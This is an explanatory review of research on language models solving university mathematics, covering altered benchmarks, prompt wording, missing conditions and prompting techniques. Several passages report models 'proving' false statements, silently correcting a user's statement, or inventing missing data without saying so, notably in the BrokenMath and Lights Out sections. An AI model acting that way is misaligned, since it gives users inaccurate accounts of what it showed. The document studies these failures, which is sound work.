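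Checking each move can also make very long solutions possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used small models without long reasoning to move 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

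pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 99% and k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, so the whole solution would succeed about 99% of the time. But the researchers had already divided the task into steps, and finding the steps is often the hard part of a university proof.

### Changing a familiar problem

Altering a known problem tests the effect of unfamiliarity more directly. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) used 522 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for North American undergraduates. The researchers made new versions of 100 of these by renaming variables, rewording the text and, in 37 cases, also changing numbers.

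One problem from 2011 asks how many points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 can't be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. The altered version raises the largest coordinate to 4680, which changes the answer to 23,398. Both answers equal 5N − 2, where N is the largest coordinate. Remembering 10,053 doesn't help with the altered version, but a solver who understands the first solution can easily adapt it.

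On the original problems, o1-preview scored 41.9% and GPT-4o 19.3%, and most models did worse on the altered versions. The paper reports o1-preview's drop inconsistently, as 19.6 percentage points in one place and 17% in another. Memorisation can create a large gap between scores on the original and altered problems. After the researchers deliberately trained a model on the original problems, its score on 100 of them rose from 23% to 80%, but its score on the altered versions rose only from 12% to 33%.

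Those changes leave the solution method intact. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also includes small changes that stop the original method from working. It takes 279 of the hardest problems from a collection of school competition questions and adds a simple and a hard variation of each.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
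| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

The simple changes made no real difference to the two reasoning models, but the hard ones cost each of them over 15 points.

One original problem has ten people at a round table and asks for the probability that three people chosen at random sit next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in 10 of these the three are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a random order, and the problem asks for the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. The three must still be consecutive, and the person in the middle must go second, which has probability 1/3, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

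Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it replaced the new condition with the old one, which follows from the new condition but isn't equivalent to it, and answered 1/12.

Habit can't explain the whole drop in scores, because the hard variations also require more advanced methods. Huang and colleagues attributed about 40% of the 20 o1-mini errors they examined to memorised methods or assumptions. The sample is small and all four models are now old, but the finding shows why a problem that looks familiar can be riskier than its course level suggests.

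### Finding the key idea

In *The Missing Primitive*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined how often models fail because they miss one observation, like the colours in the domino puzzle. They used 182 problems from the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI, and asked models to state the key idea, to solve the problem, and to solve it with the idea supplied.

| Model | Found the key idea | Solved the problem alone | Solved it with the idea supplied |
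|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 67.0% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.3% | 50.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 41.8% | 44.5% | 68.7% |

Across the 12 models tested, 83.6% of failures were on problems where the model hadn't found the key idea when asked for it. Xing and colleagues therefore describe finding that idea as the main bottleneck.

That figure can't apply to GPT-5.4, which failed to solve 60 problems but missed the key idea on only 32. It must have found the idea in at least 28 of its failures. The researchers found that in such cases, it often lacked a technical fact or made a mistake in carrying out the argument. Weaker models seem to need the key idea more, while the strongest one also needs help turning it into a solution.

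The benefit of a hint may be overstated here, because some descriptions of the key ideas may reveal more than a tutor's hint would. GPT-5.4 drafted the descriptions with access to the full solutions, and three experts then reviewed them.

### Research problems

ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten research problems in the second round of First Proof, in June 2026 (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but could consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck.

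The scores are ranges because some proofs were borderline. Graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, as a journal might. With only ten problems, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so the test gives only a rough estimate of the success rate for research mathematics.

An AI system solved one problem using a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had considered but found too tedious. A long, tedious argument can therefore be much harder for a mathematician than for a model with enough computing time.

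AI has also helped resolve some long-standing open problems, often by searching through many candidates and checking each one. Ju and Dong describe Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes programs that construct mathematical objects, and software scores the results. The model then tries to improve on earlier programs. AlphaEvolve found a better construction for the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions. The problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size.

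This is very different from the success rate on a single question. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. A student who asks once has only that chance, but in 5,000 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Researchers with a reliable way to check the results can then discard the failures and publish the one that worked.

The choice of problems also affects how capable a system appears. A solved open problem makes the news, while the others that the same system tried may never be mentioned. Ju and Dong point out that systems like AlphaEvolve depend on a well-defined scoring function, which an ordinary proof exercise doesn't have.

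### How the drop has moved since 2023

In the early tests, accuracy fell sharply as school and undergraduate problems got harder. GPT-3.5 missed about half of the hardest questions on the Korean entrance exam, and GPT-4o's marks at Warwick were lower on material beyond the first year. On the original Putnam problems, GPT-4 scored 11.3%, compared with 41.9% for o1-preview.

Newer reasoning models do well on much harder problems, as o3-mini did on Peking University's doctoral qualifying problems and GPT-5 Pro did on the proofs in *QEDBENCH*. By June 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro could solve about half of a small set of research problems. These tests differ too much in their problems and marking to plot the results on a single curve, but the sharp drop in accuracy clearly now comes at a higher level of difficulty.

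Course level therefore predicts less reliably than it used to whether ChatGPT will get a question right. GPT-5.5's most common failure on advanced proofs was misreading the problem or trying to prove the wrong thing, which can happen in any course. ChatGPT may now be more likely to fail on a second-year exercise with one unusual condition than on a standard theorem from a graduate textbook.

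## How much does the wording of the problem matter?

A student who copies a problem into ChatGPT can leave out a condition, add irrelevant details, or mistype a symbol and make a true statement false. These mistakes differ in how they affect the problem specification, which is the data, conditions and definitions that determine what counts as a correct answer.

### One exercise in four versions

The table shows a first-year exercise on differential equations, written in four ways.

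| Version | Problem | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A function y satisfies y′ = 6 − 3y and y(0) = 5. Find y(1). | y(t) = 2 + 3e^(−3t), so y(1) = 2 + 3e^(−3), or about 2.15. |
| Missing condition | A function y satisfies y′ = 6 − 3y. Find y(1). | The value depends on y(0): y(1) = 2 + (y(0) − 2)e^(−3). What is y(0)? |
| Irrelevant data | A function y satisfies y′ = 6 − 3y and y(0) = 5. Another solution of the same equation, z, has z(0) = 7. Find y(1). | About 2.15, as in the complete version. The solution z plays no part. |
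| False claim | A function y satisfies y′ = 6 − 3y and y(0) = 5. Prove that y(t) = 2 for some t > 0. | The claim is false, because y(t) − 2 = 3e^(−3t) is always positive. It is true that y(t) tends to 2 as t grows. |

Only the complete version and the version with irrelevant data have a final answer that software could check against a key. If a model answers "2.15" when the starting value is missing, it has made up a starting value, even if that value happens to match the one the student left out.

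### Vague and detailed prompts

Kim (2025) reports in *DETAIL Matters* that detail had a very large effect on accuracy. GPT-4 wrote 30 reasoning tasks, six of them mathematical word problems, and then rewrote each one at two lower levels of detail. The average prompt shrank from 124 tokens to 57. On the mathematical tasks, accuracy was 0.92 with detailed wording, 0.69 with moderate and 0.45 with vague.

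However, GPT-4 was instructed to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints" when rewriting. Removing a constraint, unlike removing a hint about where to start, can change the correct answer, but the answer key stayed the same. If a rewrite of the exercise above dropped y(0) = 5, a formula in terms of y(0) would be correct, but the answer in the key would still be 2.15.

A few such changes would be enough to produce the whole effect. Suppose vagueness did no harm in itself, but three of the six vague versions were missing a necessary condition. A model that solved 92% of the complete problems and none of the incomplete ones would score 0.46, almost exactly what Kim found.

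Nobody knows whether this happened, because no person checked the rewrites. Kim measured each prompt's perplexity, which is how hard the text is for a language model to predict, but that can't show whether two prompts have the same answer. The differences between types of task fit this explanation. Accuracy also fell sharply on logic puzzles, where every clue matters, but barely changed on decision-making scenarios, which often have no single right answer.

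Another weakness is that GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers were correct. It is also unclear which models took the test. Kim names them as GPT-4 and o3-mini, but describes o3-mini, a later reasoning model, as a version of GPT-3.5. The model Kim calls o3-mini also scored well below GPT-4, the reverse of the Peking University result.

The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that leaving information out lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show that longer prompts are better. In the GHOSTS test, prompt length had no clear effect on the ratings.

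### The same problem told as a story

A fairer test of wording keeps the specification the same and changes only how the prompt expresses it. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Abstract to Contextual*, using 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They rewrote each problem as a realistic story and also made a harder version that hid some conditions in small puzzles. For example, instead of saying that there are 25 lights, a story might say that the lights form exactly 300 different pairs.

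GPT-5 solved 54 of the original problems, 49 of the versions written as stories and 44 of the versions with hidden conditions. The main difficulty across the models tested was turning the story back into mathematics. GPT-5 stated the underlying problem correctly about 81% of the time.

But one of the published examples has a different answer from its original. The original asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000, where N is the number of ordered triples (a, b, c) of positive whole numbers, each at most 3⁶ = 729, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. In the version with hidden conditions, a, b and c are the numbers of steps taken by three drones. These numbers "must remain below" a certain power of 3, and 250 steps are allowed but 2,000 are not.

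The only power of 3 that fits is 729, but the story's "below 729" excludes 729 itself, which the original allows. The original has 885,735 triples, so its answer is 735. The story, taken literally, has only 873,422, so its answer is 422. If the answer key still gave 735, a model that correctly answered the story as written would be marked wrong.

One faulty problem can't explain why GPT-5 solved ten fewer. It does show how easily a rewrite can change the specification, since the human experts who reviewed the problems for equivalence missed the change.

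### Irrelevant sentences

In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to school word problems. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%, and the solver must find his profit. The value rises to $200,000, so the profit is $70,000. One altered version adds "He keeps running to exercise", and another adds "He runs 60 meters each sprint".

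Adding a single sentence without numbers made little difference to most models' accuracy. Adding sentences with numbers lowered it much more, especially for small models. The table shows accuracy on the original problems, with one such sentence added, and with two added for every sentence in the original.

| Model | Original | One sentence with numbers | Twice as many as in the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
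| OpenAI o3 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 84.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.0% | 61.6% | 48.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5% | 47.5% | 12.0% |

The other models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three more Qwen mathematics models, two small models based on DeepSeek-R1, and Gemma 2 9B. Nine of the 13 were small open models, so the collapse of Gemma 2 2B is a poor guide to ChatGPT. But OpenAI's models were also affected. With the largest number of irrelevant sentences, o3's error rate rose from 2.6% to 6.1%. On the harder problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 80.7%.

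Numbers may not be the only cause. The sentences without numbers were general facts, while those with numbers came from other word problems, so they looked more like data. *DAGGER* (2026), which tested small models on Bangla word problems, found that the most harmful distractors were about people or things related to the subject of the question. A borrowed sentence can also change the problem by accident. If "He pays $2,000 for paint" were added to Josh's story, subtracting that from his profit would be reasonable.

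Sun and colleagues also deleted the question and found that models still gave the expected answer to 20% to 40% of the problems. They suggest that the models may have relied on memory, which is possible, but many of these questions are easy to guess. After reading what Josh paid and how much the house rose in value, most people would expect a question about his profit.

### Missing information

The best-known figures on incomplete problems come from physics. In *Examining the Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Science and Engineering Problem-Solving*, Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT (GPT-4) 40 homework problems from a university engineering course. It solved 10 of the 16 problems that included all the necessary data (62.5%), but only 2 of the 24 that didn't (8.3%).

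One of the complete problems is to find how strong a rope must be to pull a 500-pound log up a 30-degree slope with a friction coefficient of 0.8. The answer is 500 × (sin 30° + 0.8 cos 30°), or about 596 pounds. One of the underspecified problems is to find an equation, without any measurements, for how strong a wall mount must be to stop a dresser from tipping over when a child climbs it.

Suppose the child has weight w and pulls down at a distance d in front of the dresser's front edge. The dresser has weight W, with its centre of mass a distance c behind that edge, and the mount is at height h. Balancing the turning forces about the front edge gives the force on the mount:

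F = (wd − Wc)/h

The student then has to look up or estimate realistic values.

ChatGPT wasn't given the same problems with and without the missing data, so missing data may not fully explain the gap. Half of its 28 failures came from a wrong picture of the physical situation. In a problem about a San Francisco tower that stands on a concrete slab and 950 piles, the missing information was the density of concrete. But ChatGPT left out the weight of the slab and piles altogether, and knowing the density wouldn't have fixed that.

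Wang and colleagues also didn't credit ChatGPT for noticing that information was missing. When it said it needed more, they told it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. That suits engineering, where estimating is part of the job, but in the exercise with no y(0), any assumed value would be arbitrary.

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored how models respond when a problem is missing information. They removed or altered a condition in complete problems, mostly in school-level mathematics and logic. Three people with graduate degrees checked the resulting 274 problems. A reply scored 0 for inventing the missing information without saying so, 25 for stating an assumption, 50 for declining to answer, 75 for giving a formula with the unknown in it, and 100 for asking for the information.

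GPT-5 averaged 20, and the other models listed with it scored between about 4 and 12. In one problem, a student answers all ten questions in a contest and scores 29. In the original version, a right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, so she got 7 right. The altered version leaves out both point values, but a model may invent them and give a definite answer anyway.

An average of 20 could mean that GPT-5 silently invented something in anywhere from about 20% to about 80% of its replies. The rate is about 20% if all its other replies stated an assumption, and about 80% if they all asked for the missing information.

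The scale also gives low scores to answers that rest on an assumption, even a stated one. In one problem, [n] means the sum of the factors of n, but the altered version defines it only for n below 10 and then asks for 11. Extending the definition gives [11] = 12 and [12] = 28. A model that answered 28 and mentioned the extension would score 25, half as much as one that declined to answer, though most students would probably find the 28 more helpful.

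The way developers train reasoning models may encourage them to fill in information missing from a problem. Tong and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for correct final answers to complete problems, and its score on incomplete ones fell from 22.8 to 8.7. When they also rewarded good replies to incomplete problems, that score reached 51.7, while accuracy on school word problems fell by about 2 points. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that training on questions with missing premises did not reduce accuracy on 450 harder competition problems.

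When models do ask for clarification, they seem to ask about the right thing. In a block-building task in *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models asked 168 clarification questions, nearly all about the colour or number that the instructions had left out. But a missing colour is much easier to notice than a missing condition in a theorem. The user also may not know the answer. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trained models to ask for missing premises, but in its tests a simulated user always supplied the right one.

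### False statements

A student can accidentally ask for a proof of something false by mistyping a problem. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to make 501 plausible but false statements. For example, they took a problem that was to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root and changed it to proving that all its roots are real.

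GPT-5 "proved" 28.5% of the false statements, the lowest rate of the 11 models. The rate was 46.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A model sorted the replies, and its labels matched human labels for 95% of a sample.

GPT-5 was more likely to "prove" a false statement when the original problem was harder. On proof problems, it "proved" the false version 20.8% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.2% of the time when it couldn't. A student who mistypes a statement is therefore most likely to get a proof of it when the problem is hard, which is also when the student is least likely to notice the mistake.

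The word "prove" may be part of the cause. Petrov and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, and it tried 97.7% of the time. They take this as evidence that the model goes along with whatever the user claims. But a model can try to prove a statement without knowing that it is true, and trying is usually sensible because textbook statements that follow "prove that" are almost always true.

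Neutral wording doesn't completely remove this tendency to accept false statements. In a March 2026 test, Dekoninck and colleagues gave models 56 true statements from research papers and a false version of each, and asked whether each was true or false. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged 81.3% of the true statements but only 60.7% of the false ones. Random guessing would get 50%.

One of their earlier pairs shows how small the change can be. In the game Lights Out, every point of a network has a light that starts on, and pressing a point switches its own light and those of its neighbours. In the theorem, pressing every point once is the only way to turn all the lights off exactly when every point has an even number of neighbours and the total number of matchings is odd. A matching is a set of lines in which no two share an endpoint, and the empty set counts as a matching. The false version replaces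 "matchings" with "perfect matchings", which are matchings that reach every point.

A square with four points is enough to refute the false version:

1. Each light responds to every press except one at the opposite corner. It must change an odd number of times, so the total number of presses minus the presses at the opposite corner must be odd.
2. This holds for all four corners, so either every corner gets a press or none does. With no presses the lights stay on, so pressing all four is the only solution.
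3. The square has seven matchings: the empty one, four with one line and two with two lines. Seven is odd, as the true theorem requires.
4. Only the two matchings with two lines are perfect. Two is even, so the false version wrongly excludes the square.

GPT-5.4 handled the false version correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it in only one of four attempts. In another attempt, Claude claimed to have proved the false statement, and in the other two it corrected the statement without saying so. A silent correction can also mislead students, because the proof is then of a different statement from the one they typed.

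The newest OpenAI models are much better at this. In September 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 53 false research claims and the 53 corresponding true ones, with two attempts at each. GPT-6.1 Sol came out between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, the versions ChatGPT subscribers now have.

| Response | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a full proof | 70 | 2 |
| Admitted that its proof was incomplete | 34 | 49 |
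| Rejected the claim | 2 | 55 |
| Total | 106 | 106 |

The model claimed a full proof 72 times, and in 70 of those cases the statement was true. The test recorded only what the model claimed, so some of the 70 proofs may be invalid. The four responses that misjudged whether a statement was true all concerned the same question. In each, the model relied on a 1996 theorem that a new paper had just refuted.

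### Which details define the problem?

A detail belongs to the problem specification if changing it could change what counts as a correct answer. In the exercise at the start of this section, y(0) = 5 is needed to find y(1). If the question asked for the limit of y(t) as t grows, the starting value would be unnecessary, because every solution of the equation tends to 2.

The details that are easiest to leave out of a university mathematics problem are often short, such as whether a graph is finite, whether a number may be zero, or which meaning of "closed" or "dual space" the course uses. A full statement of a proof problem also includes the results that students may assume, as in UCL's Integration exam.

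Story details, names and measurements that the question doesn't use only make the prompt longer. If a student can't tell whether a detail matters, including it is usually safer, because one irrelevant sentence did little harm to the accuracy of o3 and GPT-4o, but no model can recover a missing initial condition such as y(0). Copying the original wording is also safer than paraphrasing it, as the drone problem shows.

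## Do instructions on how to answer improve accuracy?

A prompt can also include instructions on how to answer the problem, such as "work step by step" or "use only results from this course". Unlike the vague rewrites in Kim's *DETAIL* experiment, these instructions don't change the problem's data or conditions. Most seem to do little to improve current models' accuracy, although some change the kind of answer a student gets.

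### Prompts for the first ChatGPT

In January 2023, Frieder and colleagues reworded 24 olympiad prompts from the GHOSTS test. They either told ChatGPT to proceed step by step or made the task more explicit, for instance by adding "Prove that". With the reworded prompts, the 9 January version of ChatGPT made false statements and wrong computations less often, but logical errors more often. Its average rating rose only slightly.

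The extra logical errors may come from longer arguments. A proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² contains several inferences to criticise, while a bare statement of the result contains none. The experiment also mixed two kinds of rewording. It was small, and the ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt often changed between the two January versions, so chance could explain a slight improvement.

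*Assessing the Impact of Prompting Methods on ChatGPT's Mathematical Capabilities* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested ten prompts on GPT-3.5 with far more problems. These came from MATH (school competitions), GSM8K (word problems for younger pupils) and the mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that goes up to college level. The table shows final-answer accuracy without any added prompt, and how many percentage points six of the ten prompts raised or lowered it.

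| Added prompt | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| "This is a difficult question" | −1.8 | −5.8 | +3.0 |
| Act as an accurate calculator | −2.4 | −30.8 | +0.2 |
| Act as a very confident person | +2.4 | −7.9 | −17.5 |
| Act as a very unconfident person | −2.2 | −24.0 | −5.4 |
| Act as a person who explains nothing | −6.4 | −63.2 | −58.7 |
| Chat about mathematics first | +1.2 | −28.0 | +11.8 |

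None of the ten prompts improved accuracy on all three collections. A chat about mathematics made ChatGPT much more accurate on the MMLU questions but less accurate on GSM8K, so testing it on only one of these collections would have been misleading.

Banning explanations had the biggest effect, because it took away the written working that GPT-3.5 needed. But part of the drop may have occurred because the grading script couldn't read some of the model's short replies. GPT-3.5 scored only 20.8% on MMLU, where random guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

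### Why "step by step" now adds so little

Step-by-step prompting works by getting a model to write its working before its answer. An explanation that comes after the answer can't improve it.

Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2025), in *The Impact of Role Design in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o with four different instructions on multiple-choice questions from MATH. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and should be close to accuracy here because the correct answers were spread evenly over the options.

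| Instruction | No examples | Three examples in the same message |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the answer as a single letter | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Solve the question and give a single letter | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Give the letter, then explain | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Explain, then give the letter | 0.45 | 0.49 |

GPT-4o seems to have scored 0.49 in the third row by working the problem out first, despite the instruction to give the letter first. Without examples, it kept to the required format in only 29% of its replies. When examples were added, it kept to the format every time, and its score fell to 0.31.

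Models often reason step by step without being asked, which explains why newer tests find such small gains from prompting them to do so. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step prompting with two kinds of direct answer. For the first, they asked for the final answer without any working. For the second, they wrote the start of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 more tokens, so it had no room to reason.

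Suppose a model has accuracy C with step-by-step prompting and accuracy F when it has no room for working. When someone asks for the answer alone, it writes out its working anyway on a share w of the questions. If those answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones and the others are as accurate as forced ones, its accuracy is wC + (1 − w)F. The gain from step-by-step prompting is then

C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F)

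The strongest model tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial Chinese model, run with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition problems, its accuracy was 16.0 points higher with step-by-step prompting than with forced answers. But it gave long answers to 79% of the problems even when told to show no working, so the formula predicts a gain of only 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, over simply asking for the answer. The measured gain was 2.7 points.

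Most students paste in the question and add no instructions. When Ariel and colleagues gave no instruction about working, nearly every answer to the GSM8K problems was longer than 16 tokens. That puts w close to 1, so the formula predicts almost no gain from adding "work step by step". The prediction is rough, because some long answers only restate the question and the experiment didn't test any of the models in ChatGPT.

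In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025) gave 200 exam questions from Tel Aviv University to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, five times with the line "Solve it step by step" and five times without. The two prompts gave comparable results, as the formula would predict. The plain prompt contained only an instruction to solve the question, and the request for a final answer came in a second message, so both models could write out their working with either prompt.

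The instruction seemed to help GPT-4o on some topics and hurt it on others. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 69% on the limits of sorting algorithms but fell from 49% to 38% on selection algorithms. These topics had 17 and 21 questions respectively, so each change amounts to two or three questions. A student who tried the instruction on one problem sheet could easily conclude that it helps or that it does harm.

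There's even less reason to expect a gain with a reasoning model, which, unlike GPT-4o, writes long working by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises developers that telling its o-series reasoning models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes make the results worse. This advice comes from the company that sells the models and isn't backed by published test results, but it fits what Ariel and colleagues measured.

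Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested seven small open reasoning models on school and competition mathematics and found that step-by-step prompts or worked examples raised accuracy in 72% of cases.

However, their results without any instructions are strangely low. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, their largest model solved only three, while a much smaller one solved 11. Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" raised the larger model's score from three to four and cut the smaller one's from 11 to one. Such erratic scores suggest that something in the setup, such as replies that ended too early or repeated themselves, affected the results more than the models' mathematical ability did. The study is a reason not to rule out that instructions help small models, but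 it provides little evidence about ChatGPT.

### Acting as an expert or a student

A persona is an instruction such as "You are a professor of mathematics". It could help because a model predicts text from the preceding text, and in the training data, text by mathematicians contains more correct mathematics than text by the general public. But a persona adds no information about the problem, and a textbook exercise already looks like mathematics.

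*Principled Personas* (2025) sets the modest standard that a model should be at least as accurate with an expert persona as with no persona. The confident persona that Chen and colleagues used lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on two of three collections, although confidence isn't quite the same as expertise.

Later research hasn't found a reliable benefit either. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that the effects of personas on accuracy can be small, vary from question to question and are hard to predict. One 2026 test it covers found that expert personas helped on some kinds of task but made models worse at recalling knowledge.

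It is unknown whether telling ChatGPT to answer as a student affects its accuracy. Researchers at UCL told GPT-4o to answer like a mathematics undergraduate in a UK exam, but they did this for every question, so they had no marks without the instruction to compare.

### Following worked examples

A worked example shows the model what a good answer looks like, including its notation and level of detail, and can also demonstrate a method. But the model may copy a feature of the example that doesn't suit the new problem.

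*Prompt the problem* (2024) shows how this can happen. The study used three puzzles to compare four techniques: giving the problem alone, step-by-step prompting, inviting the model to ask questions first, and including a similar problem with its solution. In autumn 2023, the researchers tried every technique on every puzzle 30 times with each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with a plugin for the mathematics software Wolfram, producing 1,080 outputs.

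In one puzzle, the solver must bring back exactly six quarts of water using a four-quart pail and a nine-quart pail. The worked example asked for five quarts, which is easier because the solver only has to fill the larger pail and pour off four.

1. Fill the nine-quart pail and pour off four quarts twice, emptying the small pail each time. One quart is left.
2. Pour that quart into the small pail, which now has room for three more.
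3. Fill the large pail again and top up the small one. This takes three quarts and leaves six.

The example demonstrates subtraction, but the puzzle depends on leaving one quart in the small pail, and nothing in the example hints at that.

The prompting technique had no significant effect on whether answers were correct, but the model did. The odds of a correct answer were about 24 times as high with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5. This figure is very uncertain because the study used only three school-level puzzles, and repeating them does not make up for the lack of variety. For the same reason, the study could have missed a modest benefit from one of the techniques. Answers given after a worked example were less likely to mention a solution strategy than those given after step-by-step prompting.

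Rouzegar and Makrehchi's GPT-4o scores are also mixed. Typing three examples into the message raised the score with two of the four instructions and lowered it with the other two. Examples worked best when the researchers entered them as earlier turns of the conversation, with the solutions written as the model's replies. This raised the "explain, then give the letter" score from 0.45 to 0.53. Ordinary ChatGPT users can't do this, because they can't write the model's replies.

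Examples that contain only answers can lower accuracy. When Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K problems in the prompt with answers but no working, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0% and accuracy fell by 5.7 points on average. The models had apparently learned from the examples to answer briefly. A student who includes an example should therefore include its full solution.

### Course limits, full proofs and checks

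For the other common instructions, the evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from the mistakes they are meant to prevent.

The strongest case is for an instruction to use only results from the course, since GPT-4o lost marks in UCL's Integration exam for assuming later material. For example, L'Hôpital's rule finds the limit of (sin x)/x as x tends to 0 by replacing the numerator and denominator with their derivatives, which gives (cos x)/1 and a limit of 1. But many courses use this limit to prove that the derivative of sin x is cos x, which makes the argument circular in those courses. The argument is valid in a course that defines sine by a power series. ChatGPT can't determine which case applies unless the student describes the course in the prompt.

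Naming the course may not be enough to show which theorems the student can use, because syllabuses differ. Listing the allowed theorems is clearer, but it can also make the problem harder, since the easiest proof may use a theorem that isn't on the list.

Asking a model to justify every step is meant to prevent small gaps like the one in GPT-5 Pro's proof about √3 and √5. But the wording needs care because "prove that" may encourage a model to argue for a false statement.

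Asking ChatGPT to check its answer should help most when the check uses a different method from the original calculation. In UCL's question about y⁷ ≡ 12 (mod 41), substituting a wrong value of y back into the equation would have exposed the mistake, whereas rereading the algebra might have repeated it.

Asking a model to check its work more doesn't always improve accuracy. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) used a series of prompts to make answers longer, from "Show your work step by step" up to an instruction to check every step twice. On two sets of school mathematics problems, the small model Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors when its answers were of intermediate length. The larger DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern.

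### Thinking time and code

Giving Qwen4-Max room for a longer answer and telling it to reason raised its accuracy about six times as much as the instruction alone did. Room for a longer answer also helped the 29 smaller models in the study. On the problems where they wrote long answers despite being told not to, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% when the researchers forced short answers to the same problems.

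A student who wants more reasoning from ChatGPT should therefore change the thinking level before rewording the prompt. The gain is easiest to see when ChatGPT goes from almost no working to some working. It is much less clear how much going from Medium to High helps with ordinary coursework. In *Using GPT-5.5*, OpenAI tells developers to raise the level only when their own tests show a measurable improvement, and warns that more effort can lead to overthinking when the instructions conflict or don't make clear when to stop.

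The same guide recommends stating the desired result and leaving the method to the model, unless the exact method matters. The method often matters in a mathematics course. If the exercise is to find an integral by substitution, the prompt should specify substitution, because a correct answer by another method may earn few marks.

Code helps with a different kind of error, such as the wrong eigenvalues in GPT-4o's UCL answers. In *Prompt the problem*, however, adding the Wolfram plugin to GPT-4 did not significantly change correctness. Those puzzles involve little arithmetic, so there was little for the plugin to correct, and GPT-4 never used it on the pails problem.

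A program could also have solved that puzzle by searching at most 50 whole-number combinations, since the small pail holds 0 to 4 quarts and the large one 0 to 9. But the user or the model first has to see that the puzzle can be turned into a search. GPT-4 could already write Wolfram Language code and run it through the plugin, so having the tool wasn't enough. An instruction to use code makes the most sense for numerical answers, large matrices and claims with a finite number of cases.

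### Do students with better prompts reason better?

Supriadi and Suherman (2026), in *Integration of generative AI in creative mathematics learning*, looked at the prompts students write on their own. They gave 85 first-year mathematics education students in Indonesia three integral problems designed to cause errors when an AI system gets poor instructions. The students could use AI, and the researchers rated their prompts and the reasoning on their final worksheets.

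| Type of prompt | Accepted a wrong answer | Partly sound | Sound but incomplete | Accurate and rigorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the problem | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Added a basic instruction | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Gave context | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Set out steps | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Challenged and corrected the AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

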